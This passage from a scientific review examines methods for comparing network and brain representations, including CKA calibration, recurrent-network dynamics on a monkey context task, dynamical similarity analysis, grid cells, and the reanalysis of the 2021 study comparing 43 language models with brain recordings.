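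Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks matched in which items were close but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on these local relationships.

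It is unclear how much this undermines the 600-network analysis. Shen and colleagues used uncalibrated CKA, and more capable language models tend to be wider. But they compared networks at a fixed relative depth, which avoids the search over layers, and they had about 25,000 stimuli per person. If each score used all of them, width should inflate the scores much less than with 1,024 items. Recomputing the scores with shuffled pictures would show how much of the correlation remains.

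### What the remaining agreement consists of

In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the set, so comparing them isn't a very local test. The set may contain only a few vehicles, in which case both networks will place those closest to a picture of a car. In a much larger set, the nearest neighbours in the image network can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions that name the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens as the set grows. The overlap between one image network and one language model was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. It fell much less for pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data. When Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% instead, agreement between the image network and the language model stayed stable. They conclude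 that such networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks was weaker for recent models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and measures the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. This agreement survived calibration and generally grew with ability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend with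 ability flattened. However, the stricter settings of this test are so demanding that any noisy system would do badly. A 10% mismatch in length gets 91% credit at the most tolerant setting but almost none at the middle one.

Spanning trees may reflect global structure less than they seem to, because every tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that such links made up about 88% of those that the two trees shared in the pairs it studied. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but no trend with size was established.

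Shi and colleagues also question the case against global convergence. When Gröger and colleagues calibrate the highest score across layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that really match. In LLaMA-1, a family of language models, this calibration turned a positive trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend stayed positive when the layer was fixed in advance at the middle or end of the network. The reanalysis shows that raw CKA scores are unreliable evidence for global convergence, but it doesn't rule out such convergence. There is better support for the claim that image networks and language models agree, well above chance, on which broad kinds of things belong together.

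### Whether the best score finds the right model

Even a well-calibrated score might favour the wrong network. Model-recovery tests, where researchers already know the right answer, can reveal such mistakes. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes one with 20 image networks and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out.

In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, researchers fitted each of 20 networks to human choices with a linear map, as in an encoding model. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices about as variable as the human ones, and tested which of the 20 networks, each with a newly fitted map, predicted those choices best. Guessing would identify the network that generated the choices 5% of the time. The method's success rate improved with more data but levelled off below 80%, even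 with millions of artificial choices. One network, a version of CLIP (which learns by matching pictures with captions), repeatedly predicted the choices best when another network had generated them.

The researchers traced the errors mainly to the linear map, which changed the geometry of the networks' representations as it fitted them to the data. The errors are therefore weak evidence of convergence, although networks that were nearly the same would also be hard to tell apart. The most flexible map predicted human choices best, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. Brain studies that rank networks by encoding models use the same kind of map, usually with far fewer stimuli and noisier data. The recovery test also had the advantage that one of the candidates was the source of the data, which is not true in brain studies.

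## Recurrent networks and brains solving the same task

Brain scores, RSA and CKA compare patterns of activity, but in their basic forms they ignore the order in which the patterns occur. Order matters in tasks that unfold over time, such as weighing evidence or holding something in memory. Neuroscientists therefore train recurrent networks on tasks that they also give to animals, and compare how activity changes from moment to moment in the networks and in the animals' brains.

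### A decision that depends on context

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge a cloud of moving red and green dots. On each trial, a cue indicated whether the monkey should report the main direction of motion or the more common colour, which it did by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue. The dots were noisy and stayed on for three quarters of a second, so it helped to add up evidence over time. The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

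Most of these neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice. Mante and colleagues therefore studied the whole population in *state space*, which has one axis for each neuron. Three neurons firing at 10, 4 and 7 spikes a second put the population at the point (10, 4, 7), and as their firing changes, the point traces a path. The researchers reduced these axes to four, one each for choice, motion, colour and context.

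When only motion counted, colour still pushed the activity in the prefrontal cortex along the colour axis, but had little effect on the choice. The paths of this activity showed no sign that the brain filters out irrelevant information in sensory areas, before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, as a common hypothesis held. In one of the two monkeys, however, the researchers could not separate the activity for colour from the activity for choice.

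They then trained a recurrent network on the same task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a signal for the context, and its output gave the choice. The network reproduced the main features of the monkeys' paths. The researchers could examine the network's update rule directly, which they couldn't do with a monkey's brain.

### Fixed points, line attractors and selection

A recurrent network with the rule h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)) may have *fixed points*, which are states that stay unchanged while the input is constant, so that h = F(h, x). A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable if they move away. A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts states from some directions and repels them in others.

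A *line attractor* is a row of fixed points that attracts states from either side. It works like a level trough, where a ball pushed up the side rolls back down but a ball pushed along the floor stays where it stops. This suits a decision that depends on accumulated evidence, because the position along the line records the total so far. Each new piece of evidence moves the state along the line, and the state stays there until the next piece arrives.

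Mante and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in their trained network, together with a *selection vector* that determines how far each input moves the state along the line. Suppose, as an invented example, that the state consists of three numbers: c for choice, m for motion and k for colour. When motion counts, the rule at each step is

- new c = c + 0.5m
- new m = 0.5m
- new k = 0.5k

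A pulse of motion evidence sets m to 1. Over the following steps, c grows by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 1, while m fades. A pulse of colour evidence sets k to 1, and k fades without affecting c. When colour counts, the first line of the rule becomes "new c = c + 0.5k", and the two kinds of evidence swap effects. Both kinds always reach the network, but the context determines which one changes the choice.

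The selection vector s summarises this. The total effect of a pulse i on the choice is the dot product s · i, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the example, s is (1, 1, 0) when motion counts and (1, 0, 1) when colour counts. A motion pulse, (0, 1, 0), therefore has an effect of 1 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context.

Mante and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex selects evidence in the same way. Their network showed that the mechanism could produce paths like the monkeys', but a different mechanism might produce them too.

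### Several mechanisms, and individual rats

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out which other mechanisms could solve the task. (Mante and Sussillo are among the authors.) Evidence has to affect the choice more when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. If the line attractor points in the same direction in both contexts, the difference between the two effects is

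s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī,

where 1 marks the relevant context and 2 the irrelevant one, a bar marks the average of the two, and Δ marks the difference. The context can therefore change the input, the selection vector, or both. A change in the input can also point along the line attractor or at right angles to it, which makes three mechanisms in all. The table continues the invented example, with states written as (choice, motion, colour). In every row, a motion pulse has an effect of 1 when motion counts and 0 when it does not.

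| Mechanism | Motion pulse, relevant / irrelevant | Selection vector, relevant / irrelevant | When the contexts start to differ on the choice axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | (0, 1, 0) / (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 0, 1) | Gradually |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1, 0) / (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 1, 0) | Gradually |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1, 0) / (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) / (1, 0, 0) | At once |

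A network can also mix the three in any proportion. When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random weights, most relied mainly on selection-vector modulation, as the 2013 network did. But the researchers also used their equations to construct networks with other mixtures, which performed the task equally well and followed paths through state space much like the animals'. So the resemblance that Mante and colleagues found was not enough to identify the mechanism. Their analysis also used a linear approximation that could not have revealed changes in the input to their network.

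In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted two models to monkey recordings. In one, the context changed the recurrent dynamics, and in the other it made subtle changes to the inputs. The models performed equally well, so the recordings leave open which of these happens in the brain.

To get more informative data, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task with sounds. A rat heard 1.3 seconds of brief tones, each from the left or the right and each high or low. In one context it had to turn towards the side that had played more tones, and in the other the correct turn depended on whether more of the tones were high or low. The tones came at random but known times, so the researchers could estimate how a single tone moved neural activity along the choice axis and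 how quickly this effect diverged between contexts. An immediate difference indicates direct input modulation, and a gradual one indicates either of the other two mechanisms.

Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. All seven performed the task well, but the speed at which the contexts diverged varied between rats, and even within a rat between location and pitch. This variation could have been noise in the recordings, so the researchers tested a prediction about behaviour. If the context acts slowly, a tone heard just before the decision has no time to affect the choice differently in the two contexts. Rats with slow neural effects should therefore show less influence of context on late tones than on early ones, while rats with fast effects should show about the same influence throughout. The neural and behavioural measures correlated as predicted (−0.73), even though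 the researchers calculated them from different tones.

That agreement makes noise an unlikely explanation for the differences. The correlation is based on only 14 measurements, two from each rat, and the method cannot separate the two gradual mechanisms. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that the brain has a single mechanism for a network to match, since a network might resemble one rat and not another. It also shows that a set of trained networks can miss solutions that animals may use. The networks' narrow range of solutions may depend on the task. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* describes varied strategies in networks trained on a different decision task, which combined several senses.

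### What thousands of trained networks share

If networks with different architectures all learn the same dynamics for a task, the task probably requires those dynamics, and a brain that performs the task should have them too. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues looked for such shared features. They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions (the fixed function each unit applies to its summed input), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, which gave 96 configurations. They trained each configuration from 30 random starting points on each of three tasks, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

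When their geometry was compared using CKA and a related method called SVCCA, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each network and finds the weighted sums of activity that correlate best between the two. On one task, a trained network could even be more similar by these measures to an untrained network than to another trained network with a different activation function. A high geometric score between a brain and a network might therefore reflect an incidental feature of the network's design, and the score might be low even when both solve the task in the same way.

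To compare dynamics, the researchers located each network's fixed points and examined how activity behaved around them. Here the networks were much more alike:

| Task | What the networks shared | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the latest value (+1 or −1) on each of three inputs | Eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, with saddle points that route activity between them | The geometry of the paths |
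| Produce a wave at a requested frequency | One fixed point for each frequency, with activity circling around it | Small differences in how closely the motion near the fixed point matched the frequency |
| Add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other | An approximate line attractor in each context | The arrangement of fixed points (by activation function) and the number of directions in state space used to add up the input |

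The third task is a simplified version of the one the monkeys performed. The simplest architecture added up its input along a single direction in state space, while architectures with gates, which control how much of the old state to keep, spread the sum over many directions.

Any system that adds up evidence must hold the running total when no new evidence arrives, and a line attractor is a natural way to do this. Finding one in both a monkey and a network is therefore good evidence that they share a task, but weaker evidence of any further similarity. A match in a feature that varies between architectures would be better evidence of how the brain is built.

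The study probably overstates how uniform the solutions are. For the memory task, its method could only compare networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers left out those with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total. All the networks also learned in the usual way, by small corrections to their weights. The networks that Pagan and colleagues built from equations show that other solutions exist even when training seldom finds them.

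### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires knowing the rule that governs how a network's activity changes over time, and nobody knows that rule for a brain. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a four-step method that estimates each system's rule from its recorded activity and then compares the estimates.

1. *Record activity over time* in both systems.
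2. *Add the recent past to each measurement.* This is delay embedding. Suppose that a point moves round a circle by 30 degrees a step and the recording captures only its horizontal position. A reading of 0.5 does not determine the next reading, because the point could be moving left or right. If the previous reading was 0.87, the next will be 0, and if it was 0, the next will be 0.87. Two successive readings are enough here, and more complicated systems need more.
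3. *Fit a linear operator.* This is a matrix A that predicts the next set of readings from the current one. In the circle example, the next reading is 1.73 times the current one minus the previous one. A nonlinear system can also follow a linear rule if the researcher describes it with suitable quantities. If a positive number is squared at every step, for instance, its logarithm simply doubles. The Koopman operator is the exact linear rule for all such quantities, of which there are usually infinitely many, and A approximates it with a limited number.
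4. *Compare the operators up to rotation.* Two systems may have the same dynamics but label their axes differently. DSA therefore tries every rotation and reflection C of the second system's axes and keeps the smallest difference:

d(A, B) = min ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In an example that needs no delay embedding, two systems start from the same twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. One rotates every point by 30 degrees per step, and the other by 90 degrees. Both rotations map the set of twelve points onto itself, so the two systems visit exactly the same points, and a comparison that ignores order shows no difference. RSA also shows no difference at any single step, because rotating all the points together preserves the distances between them.

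The operators are different:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A (30 degrees) | 0.87, −0.50 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| B (90 degrees) | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |

The four entries differ by 0.87, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.87 (ignoring signs). The squares of these differences add up to 2, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. Rotating the axes of the second system has no effect, because the system still turns by 90 degrees in the same direction. Reflecting the axes reverses the direction of the turn and increases the distance to 2.45. The minimum is therefore 1.41, so DSA distinguishes two systems that the other comparisons treat as identical.

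Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested DSA on simulated signals for which they knew what it should find. They mixed the signals with noise, then reduced the noise in stages. A good measure should reflect the underlying dynamics, not the noise. DSA changed by 0.017, compared with 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes analysis, which finds the best geometric fit between two sets of paths. They describe DSA's advantage in these simulations as very slight, and it gave values well above zero even when the underlying dynamics were the same.

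A test with trained networks separated the measures more clearly. Earlier work had shown that a network can solve a compound task by combining dynamics it learned on the parts. Networks that had practised more of the parts should therefore be more similar to a network trained freely on the whole task. Of the three measures, only DSA ranked the networks in the expected order, and it was the only one on which greater similarity predicted more similar behaviour. This is good evidence that DSA can detect relevant differences between artificial networks. Brains are harder to compare, because the recordings cover only some of their neurons and the right answer is unknown.

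### What the newer variants fix

DSA is slow on large collections of networks, and the user has to choose how many dimensions the fitted operator should have. An operator with too few dimensions misses part of the dynamics, and one with too many fits noise. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called fastDSA, which estimates the number of dimensions from the statistics of random noise and searches for the best rotation more efficiently. In simulations of a ring attractor (a line attractor bent into a closed loop), fastDSA was insensitive to distortions of the ring's shape but detected the change when the ring opened into a line. It still compares operators up to rotation, so any problem with that comparison remains.

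*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) introduces DFORM, a method that allows a more flexible match and avoids the linear approximation. A system's vector field has an arrow at every point in state space, showing which way the state will move next and how fast. DFORM trains a neural network to bend and stretch one system's state space smoothly until its arrows line up with those of the other. By default it compares only the arrows' directions, so it treats two points moving smoothly round a circle at 30 and 90 degrees a second as equivalent. That is reasonable for testing whether both systems cycle, but not for studying a circuit that keeps time. DFORM also needs a model of how each system's state changes. To apply it to a brain, researchers first have to fit such a model to the recordings, and any errors in the fit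 will affect the comparison.

Neither DSA nor fastDSA separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs. This matters for the context task because the mechanisms differ in whether the context changes the inputs or the recurrent rule. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a variant designed to estimate the system's own dynamics and the effects of its inputs separately.

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) raises a deeper objection by proving that matching operators by rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to have the same dynamics. The paper defines having the same dynamics as conjugacy, which means that the systems' states can be paired one to one so that paired states remain paired after every step. If f and g are the two systems' update rules and h is the pairing, then h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

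DSA can fail to detect that two systems have the same dynamics. Godara and colleagues took a system that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 0.5 at each step, and relabelled its states using an unevenly spaced scale. The dynamics were the same by construction, but the DSA distance (adjusted for the size of the operators) rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the spacing became more uneven.

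Operators can also match when the dynamics differ. Suppose one system's state is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, another's is an endless sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s, and each shifts its sequence by one place at every step. The first has two fixed points (all 0s and all 1s) and the second has three, so no one-to-one pairing of their states can preserve the dynamics. Yet their exact Koopman operators are equivalent up to the infinite-dimensional version of a rotation. Because even the exact operators match, better recordings or larger matrices would not reveal the difference.

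Godara and colleagues propose accepting only those matches between operators that come from an actual pairing of states. In their ruler example, this kept the distance below about 0.08. But they gave their method a family of possible pairings that included the right one, which nobody could do for a brain and a network. If the family is too narrow, the method will miss real matches. A small DSA distance is therefore useful evidence of similar dynamics, but it cannot establish that two systems compute in the same way.

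### The dispute over grid cells

Even a striking match between a network and the brain can depend on how researchers set up the network. Rats have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the area the animal explores. In 2018, Banino and colleagues, and separately Cueva and Wei, trained recurrent networks to keep track of position from information about movement. Some of the units developed grid-like patterns, although nobody had programmed a lattice into the networks. These results suggested that brains have grid cells because tracking position requires them.

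In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues trained many networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grids. Grids appeared only with particular settings, and how the training target represented position was especially important. If researchers choose those settings because they produce grids, the resulting similarity to the brain is partly built in. A reader who sees only the networks with grids cannot tell how many others learned the task equally well without them.

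Sorscher and colleagues, who had earlier published a mathematical theory of how grid-like units arise, replied that the theory predicted which networks would develop them. They argued that the settings are conditions that follow from the theory, so networks that don't meet them are not evidence against it.

The reply defends the theory but concedes that learning to track position is not enough to produce grids. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra conditions hold in the brain. Recordings could help settle this by showing whether the brain's position signals have the form that the networks' training targets need to produce grids. Without such evidence, the networks show one way grid cells could arise, but not that the brain's grid cells arose that way.

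## The 2021 comparison of 43 language models with the brain, and its reanalysis

Animals can't do language tasks, so researchers compare language models with brain recordings from people, mostly using encoding models. In the most cited comparison of this kind, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings in 2021. They concluded that the best models explained nearly all of the explainable activity in the brain's language areas, and that the brain, like the models, is optimised to predict upcoming words. Later analyses of the same recordings found that several of these results came from how the researchers had split the data into training and test sets.

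### Models, recordings and results

The simplest of the 43 models were static word vectors, such as GloVe. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same representation whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. A few models were recurrent networks, and most were transformers. Unidirectional transformers, such as the GPT family, learn to predict the next word using only the words before it. Bidirectional transformers, such as BERT, learn to fill in missing words using the words on both sides.

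The recordings came from three earlier experiments, each named by first author and year. The last two columns give each dataset's noise ceiling and the brain score of GPT2-XL, a unidirectional transformer from 2019 that did best overall.

| Dataset | People | What they read or heard | Recording | Ceiling | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 0.32 | About 1.00 |
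| Fedorenko2016 | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, one word at a time | ECoG | 0.17 | About 1.00 |
| Blank2014 | 5 | Eight stories of about five minutes each | fMRI | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Pereira2018 combines two experiments, with 384 and 243 sentences, and five of the ten participants took part in both. In all three datasets, Schrimpf and colleagues analyzed only the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. They fitted a regression to 80% of the data and used it to predict the other 20%, doing this five times with a different 20% held out each time. They scored each model by its best layer.

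The claim that language models explain nearly 100% of the explainable variance comes from GPT2-XL's scores on the first two datasets. It never applied to the stories, where a score of 0.32 corresponds to about a tenth of the explainable variance.

Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also tended to have higher brain scores. The correlation was 0.44 when averaged over the datasets, although it was not significant in Fedorenko2016 alone. Performance on other language tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not linked to brain scores. Models that were better at next-word prediction also more accurately predicted how long about 180 other people spent reading each word (a correlation of 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in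 the brain".

Even before training, with random weights, GPT2-XL had an average brain score of 0.51 across the three datasets. Random vectors of the same size, one for each word, scored below 0.15, so the large number of features alone did not explain GPT2-XL's score. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture itself makes a network's computations more like the brain's, much as evolution may have given the human cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

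### How shuffled data leak

The test in an encoding study is meant to show whether the regression has learned something general about how the brain responds to language, so the regression must not be able to predict the test data in some easier way. Schrimpf and colleagues used *shuffled splits*, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random. A typical four-sentence passage in Pereira2018 then had three sentences in the training set and one in the test set.

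Brain responses to neighbouring sentences are similar for reasons that have little to do with what the sentences mean. The blood response that fMRI measures is slow, and sentences in the same passage began only eight seconds apart. A person's alertness can also drift over a minute or two. Suppose a patch of cortex responds to the three sentences of a passage at 5, 6 and 7 units above its average. If only the middle sentence is in the test set, someone who knows which sentences were its neighbours can make a good guess of 6, halfway between their responses, without knowing what any of the sentences said.

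*Contiguous splits* prevent this by holding out a whole passage, sentence or story at a time. The training set then contains no neighbours of the test items, so the regression can rely only on what the held-out passage shares with other passages.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured the leak by building a model that knows only which items are neighbours. They called it the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). It starts with one feature for each sentence, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for all the others, and then blurs these features within each passage. With a mild blur, the three sentences in the example get these values:

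| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features of other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

If sentences 1 and 3 are in the training set, with responses of 5 and 7, the smallest weights that fit both give a prediction of 4.7 for sentence 2. This is closer to the true value of 6 than the 0 that OASM would predict for a sentence from an unknown passage, so OASM does well even though it contains no words. If the whole passage is held out, features 1 to 3 are zero throughout the training set and get no weight. OASM then predicts the average response for every sentence, so its score is always zero.

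With shuffled splits, OASM predicted the responses in both Pereira2018 experiments better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 63% in the smaller one. GPT2-XL could also benefit from the same leak, because it processes each sentence together with the earlier ones in the passage, which gives neighbouring sentences similar representations.

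The leak also changed which parts of GPT2-XL looked most like the brain. When Feghhi and colleagues scored each layer, the early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller one. Because shuffling nearly reversed the order of the layers, researchers can't use scores from shuffled splits even to compare one layer with another.

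The same group repeated the test with the 2021 study's regression method in a larger reanalysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). OASM, which has no linguistic content, did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. Dividing its scores by the 2021 noise ceilings would therefore give it a brain score of about 1.00 on two of them. This is enough reason to discard the figure of nearly 100% as a measure of similarity. The right figure is less clear, because Hadidi and colleagues report scores without dividing by a ceiling, and the ceiling would need to be recomputed with contiguous splits.

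Sentences in the same passage share a topic, so some of the similarity between neighbouring responses that OASM relies on probably reflects their content rather than noise. Shuffled splits make it impossible to tell how much. The problem extends beyond these three datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), which introduces a software library for encoding models, found that shuffled splits also gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones on two collections of fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Removing the samples at the boundaries between training and test data in the contiguous splits lowered the scores further.

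### The comparison repeated with contiguous splits

Hadidi and colleagues then reran the comparison between models. They tested 45 models, of which 36 came from the 2021 study, and used contiguous splits and ridge regression, which is standard in the field. GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. The claims about which models do best mostly failed:

| Finding in 2021 | Result with contiguous splits |
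|---|---|
| Models that use context score higher than static word vectors | Holds on all three datasets |
| Unidirectional transformers score higher than bidirectional ones and recurrent networks | No consistent advantage on any dataset |
| Models that score well on one dataset score well on the others | Among models that use context, significant in only one of nine comparisons |
| Better next-word predictors have higher brain scores | Not significant among models that use context |

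The last two correlations remained significant when static word vectors were included. But a few low-scoring models of a very different kind can create a correlation by themselves. If 34 models show no relationship between next-word prediction and brain score, adding two models that score far lower on both will make the best-fitting line slope upwards.

The ranking also depended on how researchers extracted a model's activity. A language model has a separate pattern of activity for every token in a sentence, while Pereira2018 has one brain response for the whole sentence. Researchers can use the pattern for the last token, as the 2021 study did, or average or add up the patterns for all the tokens. With the last token, unidirectional transformers were significantly better than bidirectional ones in 51% of pairwise comparisons on Pereira2018. With the average or the sum, the figure was below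 10%, so part of the GPT models' apparent advantage came from using the last token. This is probably because a unidirectional model has processed the whole sentence only when it reaches the last token, so only that token's pattern can summarize the sentence. In a bidirectional model, every token's pattern can draw on the whole sentence, and the last token, a full stop, has no special role.

They also corrected a mistake in the text given to the models. For Pereira2018, the 2021 study had given the models each sentence together with other passages on the same topic, in a fixed order, although participants saw the passages in random order. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge the error on the page for their code and report that the corrected scores correlate very closely with the originals.

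The reanalysis removes the 2021 evidence for a link between next-word prediction and how well models predict brain recordings, but it provides little evidence that there is no link. If the 34 models that use context predict these recordings about equally well, the differences in their scores will be mostly noise, which would not correlate with next-word prediction. The best models also differ between datasets, which suggests that the score differences are mostly noise. The reanalysis did not test the correlation with reading times.

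### What position and word rate explain

Contiguous splits stop information leaking between neighbouring items, but they don't remove confounds that recur in every passage or story, such as word position and word rate. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, so a model that only counts words can predict some of it. In Pereira2018, every sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, so longer sentences had a higher word rate.

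*Variance partitioning* measures how much a language model adds to such simple features. The researcher fits three regressions, one with the language model's activity, one with the confounds and one with both, and compares how much variance each explains in held-out data. Here is an invented example:

- language model alone: 0.10
- confounds alone: 0.08
- both together: 0.11

Adding the language model to the confounds raises the explained variance from 0.08 to 0.11, so 0.03 belongs to the language model alone. Adding the confounds to the language model raises it from 0.10 to 0.11, so 0.01 belongs to the confounds alone. The remaining 0.07 is shared, which means that either set of features can predict it. Hadidi and colleagues report the shared part as a percentage of what the language model explains, which here is 0.07 / 0.10 = 70%. In general,

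share accounted for = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(confounds)) / R²(language model),

where R² is the proportion of variance explained in the held-out data.

They found that simple features accounted for most of what GPT2-XL explained:

| Dataset | Simple features | Share accounted for | Where GPT2-XL added significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Sentence position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% | About 3% of voxels |
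| Fedorenko2016 | Word position | Over 80% | About 5% of electrodes |
| Blank2014 | Time since the story began, and word rate | Nearly 100% | No regions |

Three other language models gave similar results. The percentage for Blank2014 means little, however, because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the variance in that dataset, and dividing by a number close to zero gives an unstable result. Feghhi and colleagues had found that GPT2-XL's predictions for this dataset were no better than chance.

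The figure for Pereira2018 also needs unpacking, because GloVe is not a confound in the same sense as word rate. Its vectors encode what words mean, and the meanings of words are part of language. Feghhi and colleagues added features one step at a time, using their own static word vectors in place of GloVe, which makes the contribution of each step clearer:

| Features (each row adds to the one above) | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
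|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39% | 61% |
| Static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Vectors for different senses of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

In the larger experiment, features without linguistic content account for less than half of what GPT2-XL explains, and word meanings account for a similar additional amount. The safest conclusion about Pereira2018 is that GPT2-XL's brain score depends little on its handling of words in context, the ability that distinguishes it from older models.

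Variance partitioning also cannot show where the shared part comes from. Position might drive the brain's response, and the language model might predict that response only because it also encodes position. Or the brain might respond to content that varies with position, for example if the first sentence of each passage introduces the topic. The rise in activity across a sentence in Fedorenko2016 may reflect the brain gradually building up the sentence's meaning, in which case subtracting it removes part of what the researchers wanted to study. Hadidi and colleagues accept this and conclude that these datasets are poorly suited to determining which features of language matter. They also note that regression puts large models at a disadvantage. GPT2-XL has 1,600 units per layer and Pereira2018 has at most 384 sentences per experiment, so the regression weights fit some of the noise, which is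 hardly a problem for a confound model with five features.

The result for untrained networks is much clearer. In every dataset, position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained, and adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction.

Feghhi and colleagues also worked out how a network with random weights contains this information. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token to mark its place in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage, so the network's activity for the third sentence of one passage resembles its activity for the third sentence of another. The information about length comes from the activation function, which shrinks negative values towards zero and lets positive ones through, so the average activity is positive. If a unit averages 0.3 per token, its sum is about 2.4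 over a sentence of 8 tokens and about 4.5 over one of 15. A regression can recover the sentence's length from that sum.

An untrained transformer therefore in effect just encodes a sentence's length and position, and these datasets no longer support the claim that its architecture makes it brain-like. This also bears on a later proposal by AlKhamissi and colleagues that the brain's language system might itself resemble an untrained network whose output feeds a trained one. Hadidi and colleagues identify the AlKhamissi study as one of eight that relied on shuffled splits.

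### Evidence from other recordings

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with encoding models, published a detailed response to the 2025 preprint of the larger reanalysis. Nastase's *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025) agrees that shuffled splits were a mistake and undermine core results of the 2021 study. Nastase's main worry is that readers will take the correction as a verdict on the whole field.

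Most of the field had not made the mistake of using shuffled splits. Nastase lists papers by Caucheteux and King and by Hasson's group that used contiguous splits, and work from Huth's laboratory, which typically tests its models on a story excluded from training. Nastase has worked with Hasson's group and says the list is biased by personal familiarity. But Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies of other language datasets and found shuffled splits in only one. For years, many studies had also controlled for word rate, although fewer had controlled for position.

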